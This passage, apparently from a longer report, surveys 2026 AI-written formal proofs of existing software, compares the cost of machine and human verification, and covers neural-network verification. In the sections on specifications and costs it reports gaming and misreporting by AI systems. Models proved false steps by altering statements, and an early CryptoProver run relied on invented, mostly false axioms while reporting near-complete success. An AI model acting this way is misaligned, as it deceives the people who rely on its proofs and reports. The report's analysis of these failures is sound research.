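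The proof may be stuck because it lacks a fact about the callers. If every caller passes a block of at most 64 bytes, then n is at most 63 and the function is safe, but the model has to prove this about the callers and use it here. Alternatively, the function may have a real fault. If some caller passes longer blocks, the stuck step shows how to break the program. A block of 201 bytes that starts with the value 200 makes the function write 201 bytes into a space for 64. Running the program on that input shows whether the fault is real, and the library's developers can repeat the test without knowing anything about proofs.

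### 239 fuzz tests as theorems

A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library. A tool called a fuzzer runs the test on huge numbers of generated inputs and detects crashes. For an XML parser, the test might create a parser, give it the bytes and free its memory. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously for open-source projects.

Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope, which covers 239 tests from the 123 libraries. Each theorem has roughly this form:

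> For every input of less than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

A fuzzer can only sample these inputs. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

This approach avoids much of the work of recovering a specification because the fuzz test already determines which functions to call and in what order, and the property is the same for every library. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the conversion from tests to specifications was automatic.

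The tests resemble the harnesses that Amazon's engineers write for CBMC, but the proofs don't need CBMC's limit on loop passes. A Rocq proof can use an invariant that holds at every pass, so the same argument works for 64 bytes and for 64 million.

Claude proved the theorems about binaries for RISC-V, a family of processors with a comparatively simple instruction set. Like the earlier work on Zircon binaries, this approach doesn't rely on the compiler, and nobody has to rewrite the library in another language. But the proof can't use the structure of the source code. For example, showing that the last write in `read_name` is safe requires proving, from everything the program did earlier, that a register holds an address the program may write to.

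Proofs that language models write for existing code can be very long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, and about 180 million lines in total. By comparison, the seL4 proof had 200,000 lines when the team finished it in 2009. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines for the Anthropic project. OpenNET's total is more plausible, because 239 proofs of 600,000 lines each would come to about 143 million.

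These proofs are unusually fragile because recompiling a library can change its binary, and the old proof then applies only to the old binary. People could hardly maintain such a proof by hand. The method makes sense only if models can repair or replace proofs about as often as developers release new versions.

### The faults Claude found

OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, and others were logic errors. Anthropic writes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

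This is much better evidence about existing code than the 160 bugs that the seL4 proof exposed, because seL4 was new, while these libraries were already in use and under continuous fuzzing. It doesn't show that a proof was necessary to find the faults. Anthropic itself says that AI can now easily find bugs in most software, and a model that only read the code might have found many of the same ones. But a finished proof, unlike a search for bugs, shows that none remain for the property and inputs it covers.

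The faults also affect which version of a library has the guarantee. If one of the 239 tests can crash a library, the theorem about that test is false, and Claude could prove it only for a repaired version. That proof doesn't cover anyone still running the old release, which contains the known fault.

The small number of tests also limits the result. Libraries have about two tests each on average, and many offer dozens or hundreds of functions. The theorem does not cover programs that call functions the tests leave out, or that call the same functions with different options. The proofs would be more useful if developers wrote fuzz tests that together covered the ways real programs use the library.

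### Proofs of the right answer

Proving that a decompressor never crashes doesn't show that it works correctly, because one that always returned an empty file would never crash either. For zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude went further and proved that the implementation follows RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format.

The standard requires compressed data to start with two bytes that, read as one number, are a multiple of 31. The common header 120, 156 gives 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, which is 31 × 996. Changing the second byte to 157 gives 30,877, which isn't a multiple of 31, so the data is invalid. A decompressor that skips this check may still be free of crashes, but it doesn't follow the standard.

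The proof could rely on a standard independent of the code, as could the proof of the signature library that Li and colleagues verified with Accord. Most of the 123 libraries have no comparable standard covering everything they do.

The project also included a program built for verification, an interpreter for a subset of Python. Claude wrote it in Rust, with a Verus proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has no precise written definition, so someone first has to describe CPython's behaviour formally, and that description could be wrong. OpenNET reports that the new interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random Python programs. The roughly 850 disagreements were all in known edge cases. Amazon checked its new authorization engine in the same way, but it also had real customer requests to compare.

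### Copying CPython into Lean

Andrews and Zhang (2026) chose to verify CPython indirectly. *Formalizing CPython* describes how agents using the model Opus 5.5 rewrote CPython's functions in Lean, line by line, and then proved theorems about the copies.

One of the functions calculates how many numbers a range contains. For a range that counts upwards from `lo` and stops before `hi`, the formula is

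> length = 1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step, with the division rounded down.

Counting from 0 to 10 in steps of 3 gives 1 + 9/3 = 4 numbers (0, 3, 6 and 9). CPython does this calculation in unsigned arithmetic, where negative numbers wrap around to large positive ones. With 64 bits, for a range from `lo` = −5 to `hi` = 0 in steps of 1, `hi − 1` becomes 2^64 − 1 and `lo` becomes 2^64 − 5. The difference is 4 and the length is 5, which is correct because the two wraps cancel.

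A Lean copy with ordinary integers would also give 5, but a proof about that copy would not show that the wraps always cancel in the C code. The same gap between proof and code hid the fault in binary search. So the agents' copy uses operations that wrap around as C's do.

The agents tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. A function counted as finished only after a second agent, which had not written the copy, checked the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas in 613,318 lines of Lean. This covered 16% of CPython, not counting code with nothing to check. The work led to 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

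Lean guarantees that the theorems hold for the copies, but only tests and the second agent's review check that the copies match CPython. If a copy differs from the C function on a rare input that no test included, Lean will accept a theorem that is false for the real program. The proofs about RISC-V binaries don't have this weakness, because they start from the instructions. But people can read Andrews and Zhang's theorems and compare them with the source, and the text is about a three-hundredth as long.

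### A test program for Signal

Crash-freedom would be a poor guarantee for a messaging service, because a program that never crashes could still send every message unencrypted. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof of security properties for Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that the agents of a system called AlphaProof Code verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions, with a proof in Lean.

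A sound protocol can still be implemented incorrectly. For example, a protocol may require a new random number for every session, but a programmer may reuse an old one by mistake. The messages would still arrive, and ordinary tests might not detect the mistake. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the project looked at the implementation, where coding errors can weaken a good design.

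Verifying the binary also helps with faults where verified code meets unverified code, like the byte-order fault in libcrux, the partly verified library that Signal uses. A proof about a whole binary has to account for the code around a verified part, unless it explicitly assumes that code is correct. However, a version for another processor is a different binary and needs its own proof.

The verified binary is a small test program, not the Signal app. It includes only part of Signal's library, which it uses to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. The theorem is about one-to-one sessions, so it doesn't cover group chats. It also doesn't cover the app code that handles a message before encryption or after decryption, such as the code that displays it.

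DeepMind's page puts the proof at more than three million lines of Lean, and EconoTimes puts it at about 6.5 million. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but they probably count different things.

### The x86 problem

Most people run software on x86 or ARM processors rather than RISC-V, and their programs usually load a standard C library called glibc when they start. The Anthropic proofs cover programs that contain a simpler library, musl. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to verify programs more like those on ordinary computers. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 started this work in mid-September 2026 and published a first proof at the end of October.

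The x86 instruction set is much harder to describe formally, and glibc makes even tiny programs complicated. Before it reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, a plain C program with glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as one with musl on RISC-V. Some of them belong to `strcmp`, the function that compares two pieces of text:

| Version of `strcmp` | Instructions | Jumps | Return instructions |
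|---|---|---|---|
| musl on RISC-V | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| glibc on the x86 processor in Zellic's proof | 316 | 45 | 12 |

Both versions do the same job. The longer one uses instructions that handle many characters at once, and glibc selects it at startup depending on the processor.

Zellic's theorem covers every run of one such program, from the moment Linux starts it. Any run that reaches `main` must end in a specified way. The theorem allows a run to crash or get stuck before `main`, but restricts what the program may output by then. A program that always crashed at startup would satisfy the theorem, so a user would need an ordinary test run to check that the program works at all.

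The proof assumes one processor model, a kernel that never refuses a memory request, and no outside interference with the process. The program is single-threaded and contains its own copy of glibc. Leip presents the work as a research preview, and the published result is much narrower than Anthropic's. But it removes one reason to think binary proofs must be limited to RISC-V.

| Project | Subject of the proofs | Property | Main gaps |
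|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 239 RISC-V test programs | no crash on inputs under 64 MB; correct results for zlib | other processors, threads, dynamic linking, hardware faults |
| Andrews and Zhang | Lean copies of 4,071 CPython functions | theorems about each function | no proof that the copies match the C code |
| AlphaProof Code | a compiled test program for Signal | selected security guarantees | the app and the rest of the library |
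| Zellic and V12 | x86 programs with glibc | correct ending for runs that reach `main` | crashes before `main`, other processor models, threads |

### The dispute over what the proofs establish

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their example is a queue that several threads share. Before a prover can start, someone has to choose the property to prove, such as memory safety or the order in which items leave the queue. Someone also has to decide how memory behaves, whether an allocation can fail, and which operations other threads can interrupt. A proof can be valid even if it relies on a wrong answer to one of these questions.

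Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software packages, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. In their response, Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. They object to the conclusion that such a run shows the code to be correct, because the model wrote the description of the code, the specification and the proof, and perhaps nobody reviewed the first two.

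In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how the etcd database keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Another description stored votes in a set and so kept old votes, which the real program overwrites. Across leading models in the benchmark, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

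Models can also change a statement until it becomes provable. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 5 × 9 = 45. A model was asked to formally state a faulty version of this step, with 51 in place of 45. The model made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a theorem. Likewise, if a contract's precondition rules out every input, the function satisfies any postcondition.

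Their company, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in specifications, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But other teams had the same experience. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. For a complete cryptographic protocol, a reviewer may have to check a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

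The argument is weaker for Anthropic's crash proofs because their main statement is short and identical for all 239 programs, and people wrote the tests before anyone thought of proving them. The proofs also share one description of the processor. An error in it could undermine all of them, but reviewers have only one description to examine. Leip makes the same point about binary proofs in general, noting that a team checks the machine model once, however many programs it verifies. Specification becomes the bottleneck again when someone wants to know whether the libraries give the right answers.

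Where people write a source-level description of a program, Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program mechanically instead, as Charon and Aeneas do for Rust. A mechanical translator can be wrong too, but fixing one of its rules corrects the translation of every program that uses the rule, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. Tolmach and Klaus also suggest running the description and the real program on the same generated inputs, as Andrews and Zhang did. This takes little effort and catches some mistakes, though it doesn't prove that the two agree.

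Keles takes the criticism further and wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties of which program have been proved, and what the proof assumes. Proofs about binaries don't need to assume that the compiler is correct, but they still rely on descriptions of the processor and of how Linux treats a process. When verification took years of expert work, users could reasonably assume that a team had chosen a property worth the effort. That assumption is much weaker now that a model can produce thousands of theorems in a few weeks.

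The Signal work shows why the wording matters. Keles credits DeepMind and Anthropic with stating the limits of their proofs. But DeepMind's title refers to Signal's protocol, and so does the headline of Ferreira's (2026) news story, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Someone who read only these titles would be unlikely to guess that the theorem is about a small test program.

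Keles also reports a new concern about proof checkers. Proof assistants have had bugs that let users prove false statements, though people seldom ran into them by accident. A model that makes thousands of attempts and gets credit for any accepted proof is more likely to find one. Lean users therefore discuss whether a surprising proof exploits such a bug, and they increasingly check new proofs with a separate tool called comparator. This check is worth the small effort, but the examples above suggest that proving the wrong statement is the more common danger.

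### Forecasts, and the Linux kernel

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream, because cheaper proofs would make far more software worth verifying and people would want proofs of AI-written code. By November 2026, Keles thought this had happened, citing the number of new verification companies and the interest among prominent developers. These are signs of attention, but they don't show how much of the software in daily use has a proof, which is still very little.

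*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious. It describes widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as lower-risk targets, but says even these would need considerable resources. It also calls for concrete plans to get the verified code adopted, since verifying a repaired library doesn't protect people who keep using the old version. For larger codebases, it recommends other security measures alongside verification.

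The Linux kernel, with tens of millions of lines, is far beyond that limit, and it probably poses worse problems than its size. Anthropic's theorems concern programs that receive one input, do their work and exit. A kernel keeps running, handles events from many devices at once and uses several processors. These proofs leave out threads, and even seL4, with 8,700 lines of C, doesn't yet have a finished proof for a version that runs on several cores. The proofs about ordinary programs also assume that Linux behaves as their model describes. A proof about Linux itself couldn't assume that and would instead need descriptions of the hardware, including the devices that Linux's drivers control.

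Parts of the kernel are much easier to verify. The zlib code and the USB camera parser that Klaus's team rewrote, for example, each take a block of data and return a result without depending much on other threads. Language models could plausibly verify many such parts within a few years, starting with those that handle data from attackers. A forecast that they will verify the whole kernel needs a further reason to expect progress on concurrency and on modeling hardware. The 2026 proofs don't provide one, regardless of their length.

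## Counting the cost and choosing a route

The choice of route depends partly on cost. In one recent case, people and an AI system verified the same existing code. The Rust library curve25519-dalek implements cryptography that Signal and others rely on. Its developers report that three people spent five months of focused work verifying it. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, report that their system, CryptoProver, wrote a new proof of the unchanged code in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in model fees.

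The table lists this case with the main ones from earlier sections. The person-year figures for PikeOS and Hyper-V come from the survey by Huang and colleagues.

| Case | Size | Property proved | Effort or money | Built for proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | functional correctness | 20 person-years for the proof, 2.5 for design and code | yes |
| Amazon's authorization engine | one Java engine | functional correctness | four years | yes |
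| SeKVM's core | 3,800 lines | isolation of virtual machines | 3 person-years, including the split | mostly new code |
| PikeOS | under 10,000 lines | functional correctness of some parts | 1.5 person-years | no |
| Hyper-V | 50,000 to 105,000 lines | functional correctness of some parts | 1.5 person-years (doubtful) | no |
| PolarSSL | one SSL library | no undefined behaviour | 1 person-month | no |
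| SymCrypt in Rust | 16,700 lines | agreement with published standards | a few dollars per line, plus human review | no, but rewritten from C |
| curve25519-dalek, by people | one Rust library | functional correctness | three people for five months | no |
| curve25519-dalek, by CryptoProver | the same library | functional correctness | $467, after people had supplied the contracts | no |
| OSS-Fuzz libraries | 239 tests from 123 libraries | no crash on inputs under 64 MB | about 180 million lines of generated proof | no |

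Ranking these rows by effort per line would be a mistake. PolarSSL's person-month showed that the code was free of undefined behaviour, while seL4's 20 person-years produced a proof of everything the kernel's C code does after startup. The seL4 figure also includes nine person-years spent on reusable tools. The times for Amazon's engine and the curve25519-dalek verification are calendar time, and 180 million lines of proof can't sensibly be converted into person-years.

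Some of the figures are also doubtful. Fourteen engineers annotated Hyper-V between late 2008 and June 2009, which comes to about seven person-years if they worked full time. The survey's figure of 1.5 person-years probably covers only one piece of that work. The survey gives 31.2 person-years for seL4, perhaps because it includes later proofs. Even among systems the survey lists as functionally correct, the effort per line varies greatly. The cryptographic library HACL* took less than one person-year for 31,000 lines, while the software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station took 250 person-years for 150,000 lines, more than fifty times as much per line.

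### A 100,000-line kernel, proved by people

Suppose a company owns a kernel of 100,000 lines and wants a proof like seL4's. At seL4's rate of 2.3 person-years per thousand lines, the proof would take 230 person-years. Excluding the work spent on reusable tools lowers the estimate to 126 person-years, and using the seL4 team's forecast of six person-years for a similar proof lowers it to 69.

These estimates all assume that effort grows in proportion to size. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, examined the records of the seL4 project and found three relationships:

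- The specification of a system call grows in proportion to the C code behind it.
- The effort of writing a proof grows in proportion to the proof's length.
- The length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement, measured by the number of definitions it involves.

Together, these support Heiser's rule that effort grows with the square of the specification's length, and therefore with the square of the code's length. One likely reason is that every operation must preserve every invariant, so doubling the number of both quadruples the combinations to check. The company's kernel is 11.5 times the size of seL4, so its proof would take about 132 times as much work, or 1,450 person-years if one starts from the 11 person-years specific to seL4.

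A modular design reduces the total. If a specification of size s costs c·s² to prove, then dividing it into k equal parts that don't affect one another costs

> k × c·(s/k)² = c·s²/k.

With 11 or 12 such parts, the kernel would be back to about 126 person-years. But kernels seldom divide so neatly.

The square law is uncertain. The three relationships come from measurements of different things, and the last concerns individual lemmas, not whole specifications. In most cases, Klein and colleagues got a close fit only after ignoring definitions that a lemma mentions but its proof never uses. They also cite a study of about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs in which the law fitted only about 50 well, though software proofs were prominent among those. The figure of 1,450 is therefore too speculative to put in a budget, but it is still a good reason to distrust the figure of 126.

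They found that the length of the C code was closely related to the length of the specification, whereas a standard measure of functionality, taken from the user manual, was a poor guide to both. For existing code, an engineer can therefore use the source to estimate roughly how long the specification will be before anyone writes it.

Whether a proof is expensive depends on the alternative. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $8.7 million and give less assurance than the proof. The whole seL4 project took about 25 person-years, so it was cheaper than certification if a person-year cost less than about $350,000. But Klein and colleagues estimate that verification costs about five times as much as good ordinary engineering of embedded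 software.

### The same kernel at 2026 machine prices

Machine-written proofs for SymCrypt's Rust code cost a few dollars per line of Rust. At $3 a line, the proofs for all 16,700 lines cost about $50,000, or about 40 cents for each of the 125,000 lines of proof the agents wrote. The next table uses that price per line of proof for a proof scaled up from seL4's 200,000 lines, and an assumed cost of $200,000 per person-year.

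| | If the work grows in proportion to size | If it grows with the square of size |
|---|---|---|
| Human effort | 126 person-years | 1,450 person-years |
| Cost of human effort | $25 million | $290 million |
| Length of the proof | 2.3 million lines | 26 million lines |
| Machine cost | $0.9 million | $11 million |

The machine costs could be wrong by a large factor. SymCrypt's algorithms are largely separate from one another and follow published standards, while a kernel's functions share data and usually have no standard. Lines of Lean and lines of Isabelle also aren't directly comparable. Still, the higher of the machine costs is less than half the lower of the human costs.

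The cost of a verified result should include the money spent on failed attempts. *Vero* (2026) is a benchmark in which AI agents try to produce whole verified repositories. GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting spent $2,865 and completed 27 repositories, which is $106 per completed repository. At medium effort it spent $928 but completed only two, which is $464 each. Some of the benchmark's costs are estimates, because many runs hit a time limit before recording their usage. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one 13-hour run that cost about $1,300, and recommends comparing methods by the total cost per accepted result.

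Invariants took more than half of the work specific to seL4, and this part of the work has shrunk the most. In the CryptoProver run, the model Claude Fable 5 wrote every internal contract and proof needed to connect the library's public contracts to a set of trusted facts. General-purpose libraries of theorems are also getting cheaper. *VeriBase* (2026) estimates the model fees for building one in Lean at $431, although anyone using the library for a C or Rust program must still connect that program to its Lean version.

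People supplied everything else for CryptoProver, including the public contracts, the trusted facts and the order in which to prove the modules. The 11.4 hours do not include this preparation, so Sun and colleagues warn against comparing that time directly with the developers' five months. They had also tuned the system on this same library. They expect a large saving in human effort but did not measure it. In a second test, CryptoProver verified an existing Rust implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher for $4.14, but people first had to write and validate a formal version of the published standard.

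Someone also has to check the machine's proofs for invalid shortcuts. An early version of CryptoProver prohibited invented axioms only through an instruction in its prompt. The run cost $1,452, and the system reported that 97.1% of the work was done. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on invented axioms, ten of which were false. One amounted to assuming that any bytes are the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Five other proofs had broken neighbouring modules.

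An automatic check already prevented the model from changing the specification it was proving. Sun and colleagues then added checks that reject a step if the model adds an axiom or breaks another module. The later run added no axioms to the 48 in the trusted library. Without CryptoProver's checks and tools, a run with the same model cost $1,117 and reported success with seven errors remaining.

According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), AI has made candidate proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, changed the effort needed to trust them. Automatic checks can reduce that effort for a proof's internal steps, but people still have to read the main specification. Accord's reviewers spent 25.65 hours on contracts for 6,626 lines of C. At that rate, 100,000 lines would take about 390 hours, or ten working weeks. A full kernel specification would take much longer,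 because Accord's proofs covered mainly memory safety and correct use of the libraries. But if specifications grow in proportion to code, review should grow more slowly than the proof, so the fastest-growing part of the work is now automated.

### Keeping the proof up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program. The seL4 team recorded what different kinds of change cost, as reported in *seL4*:

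| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation with the same visible behaviour | small | low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New system call that combines existing ones | one day to design and write | under one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype modified, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities, for faster calls between programs | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

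Adding reply capabilities was a small change, but updating the proof took 17% as much effort as the original proof because the change broke invariants that the rest of the kernel relied on. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to maintenance effort. However, the team no longer had to fix implementation bugs in the code that the proof covered.

Running the proofs again after every change quickly shows what has broken. For example, a plug-in for the verifier KeY tracks which proofs depend on which contracts and reruns the affected ones. Beckert and colleagues found that proof scripts often still work after small changes. But somebody has to repair the scripts that fail, and more of them fail as the proof grows. The seL4 proofs grew from 200,000 lines to more than 600,000 as the team added properties, features and processors.

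If machine proofs are cheap, a team can generate a new proof for each release instead of maintaining the old one. At CryptoProver's price, doing this for monthly releases of curve25519-dalek would cost about $5,600 a year. Sun and colleagues don't know whether the generated proofs are easy to maintain, but that would hardly matter if each proof were replaced at the next release.

Each new proof of the 100,000-line kernel would cost between $0.9 million and $11 million, so its owners would still want to reuse most of the old proof. The time needed is also hard to predict. With another model, Claude Opus 4.8, CryptoProver took 62.3 hours instead of 11.4, which could be too long for an urgent security fix.

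Regeneration works best when the program's contracts stay the same. If a new release is meant to behave differently, someone has to change the specification and review it again. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that much new work on complex programs preserves the meaning of existing features, so the new specification follows easily from the old one. This is plausible for a faster version of a function, but less so for a change to a kernel's interface. The seL4 team added reply capabilities as an optimisation, but the change invalidated important invariants.

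### Rewriting the system or keeping it

Beckert and colleagues think that a rewrite is rarely the best option in practice, and later projects provide some evidence about their reasons.

One reason is that the new code must match the old in other respects, such as speed. Amazon's team managed this with its authorization engine, but only after writing its own compiler. At Microsoft, some of SymCrypt's algorithms still run slower in Rust than in C.

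A rewrite also loses developers' knowledge of the old code and users' trust in it. Amazon's team made up for much of this by running the new engine beside the old one on production traffic until the two agreed. That is better evidence than most software gets from years of service. However, few teams have Amazon's traffic, and this kind of comparison is harder for a kernel, whose behaviour depends on timing and attached devices.

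Their most convincing reason is that users often don't need the whole system proved. Completely rewriting PolarSSL or SeKVM would have been a very expensive way to get the guarantees listed in the first table.

AI reduces the work required by both routes. It probably favours keeping the old code for a small, self-contained library, because CryptoProver could infer the missing internal contracts without changing the program. For a large kernel, a new design is probably better because it can have more independent parts and shorter contracts, which leaves less work for both human reviewers and the prover.

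Sometimes the programming language limits the choice. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, an old language that is still widely used. Such languages may lack a precise mathematical definition and proof tools, so someone would have to build these, verify the compiled program instead, or rewrite the software.

Rewriting only part of a system is often a reasonable compromise. Beckert and colleagues recommend it for parts that engineers cannot verify in any easier way.

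### Five questions to ask in order

1. **Which property do users need?** Automatic tools and machine-written proofs can often establish a fixed rule or freedom from crashes in existing code. Full functional correctness costs much more and needs a full specification.
2. **How isolated is the part?** Engineers can prove or replace a part with a narrow interface on its own. If it shares data with everything around it, they should look for a place to put a barrier.
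3. **How often does it change?** Frequent changes require proofs that a tool can rerun or regenerate cheaply, or a barrier that keeps the changing code outside the proof.
4. **Does a specification exist independently of the code?** A published standard makes functional correctness a realistic aim. Without one, the budget must include recovering the specification.
5. **Who will check the specification and the assumptions?** If nobody has the time or knowledge to review a long specification, a short standard property is a better choice.

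The property to be proved comes first because it can be enough to decide the route. For example, a team that only needs to rule out crashes may never have to recover a full specification.

If an existing Linux network driver must not crash the machine, the sensible choice is to keep it and check it automatically at each release against Klever's rules for how drivers should use the kernel. The driver is closely tied to the kernel and changes with it, but specialists already maintain those rules. If the device is safety-critical, the better choice is a small new driver outside the kernel, like the 569-line Ethernet driver for LionsOS.

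Users of a parser that reads network messages from strangers need memory safety and correct handling of every valid message. The parser has a narrow interface, and a published standard describes its format, which seldom changes. Engineers who know the protocol can review a formal description of the format. A tool such as EverParse3D can then generate a verified replacement from that description, which the team should test on real traffic before switching. If the old parser has to stay, the team can use a language model to try to prove that the parser never crashes.

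The 100,000-line kernel is the hardest case. Suppose a company uses it to run virtual machines for different customers, who need to know that nobody else can read their data. The kernel's functions share data, and its developers change it every week. Its only specification is a manual, and few people could review a complete formal one. A full proof of the existing code would be a poor investment, even at the price of machine-written proofs. The company should move control of memory into a small verified core, as SeKVM's developers did, and leave the rest of the kernel outside the proof. If the company needs full functional correctness, as it might for an aircraft, it should start with a much smaller verified kernel such as seL4. The old system can run in a virtual machine on top while engineers move its critical functions out one at a time, as Boeing's engineers did with the helicopter.

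## Facing the same choice with trained AI models

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the program does well on a set of examples. The rest of the program is short, general-purpose code. An organisation that relies on a trained network is in much the same position as the owner of existing software, because the program is already in use, nobody designed it to be verified, and it usually has no specification.

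Researchers have drawn parts of this comparison. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, "reverse engineer" a network's parameters, much as engineers do with a binary whose source code they lack. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, note that verification has succeeded for conventionally designed systems but consider it an open problem for neural networks. Neither paper compares proving properties of an already trained network to verifying existing software, or training a network to make proof easier to building verified software from scratch. That parallel is an inference, and it fits some features of neural networks better than others.

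### Proof after training

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1:

> y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to track a range for each value, as an abstract interpreter does for ordinary code:

1. x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
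2. −x also lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(−x) lies in [0, 1].
3. The sum lies in [0, 2].

A bound of 2 is too high for the proof. As with x − y in the Astrée example, the ranges don't record that both terms depend on the same x.

Splitting the problem by the sign of x restores the connection. If x lies in [0, 1], then ReLU(−x) is 0. If x lies in [−1, 0], then ReLU(x) is 0. In both cases y lies in [0, 1], and the two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1. This bound is exact because the network computes the absolute value of x.

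In principle, splitting can settle any such question about a ReLU network. Once every ReLU's input has a known sign, the network is a linear function, and a solver can find its exact range. But n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases. Each network in ACAS Xu, a standard set of test networks for aircraft collision avoidance, has 300 neurons, so splitting could produce up to 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits.

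Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both terms gives

> y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, so the verifier gets the exact upper bound without splitting. The best current tools pass linear bounds of this kind through the network layer by layer and split only where the bounds are too loose. They prove the property, find an input that violates it, or run out of time.

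### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe compared 13 tools. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Verification researchers proposed the problems, and a set entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it, so the problems are not a random sample of what people would like to know about networks.

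These are some of the networks in the competition:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor drone | 275 | the controlled system is stable within a region |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | the class is the same throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ten properties of the advice it gives pilots |
| Vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | tiny changes to an image leave its class the same |
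| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | predictions break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | changes to one or more pixels leave the class the same |

The most common property is local robustness. For an image a and a small number ε, it says:

> If every colour value in x is within ε of the corresponding value in a, the network gives x and a the same class.

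A proof covers an enormous number of images, but all of them are nearly identical to a. The next photograph needs its own proof.

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is. Some of the VGGNet16 problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves the verifier little to explore. Another network has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The vision transformers are tiny, but their proposers still had to make them shallower and narrower and replace one of their standard operations so that verifiers could handle them. The largest language models, which are also transformers, have more than a million times as many parameters.

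The competition shows progress on small networks. When researchers first verified ACAS Xu, checking some properties took days and other checks never finished, whereas the 2026 rules allowed 116 seconds for each property. There has been much less progress on large networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same VGGNet16 as the largest network, and it had been in the competition since 2022.

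The sentence classifier shows how difficult it is to state a property about language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the small network then classifies. In one of the two data sets, the network has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. For each such question, the proposers generated rewordings and drew the smallest box that contains all their lists. A successful proof shows that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, but it doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box. Nobody verified the language model that produced the numbers.

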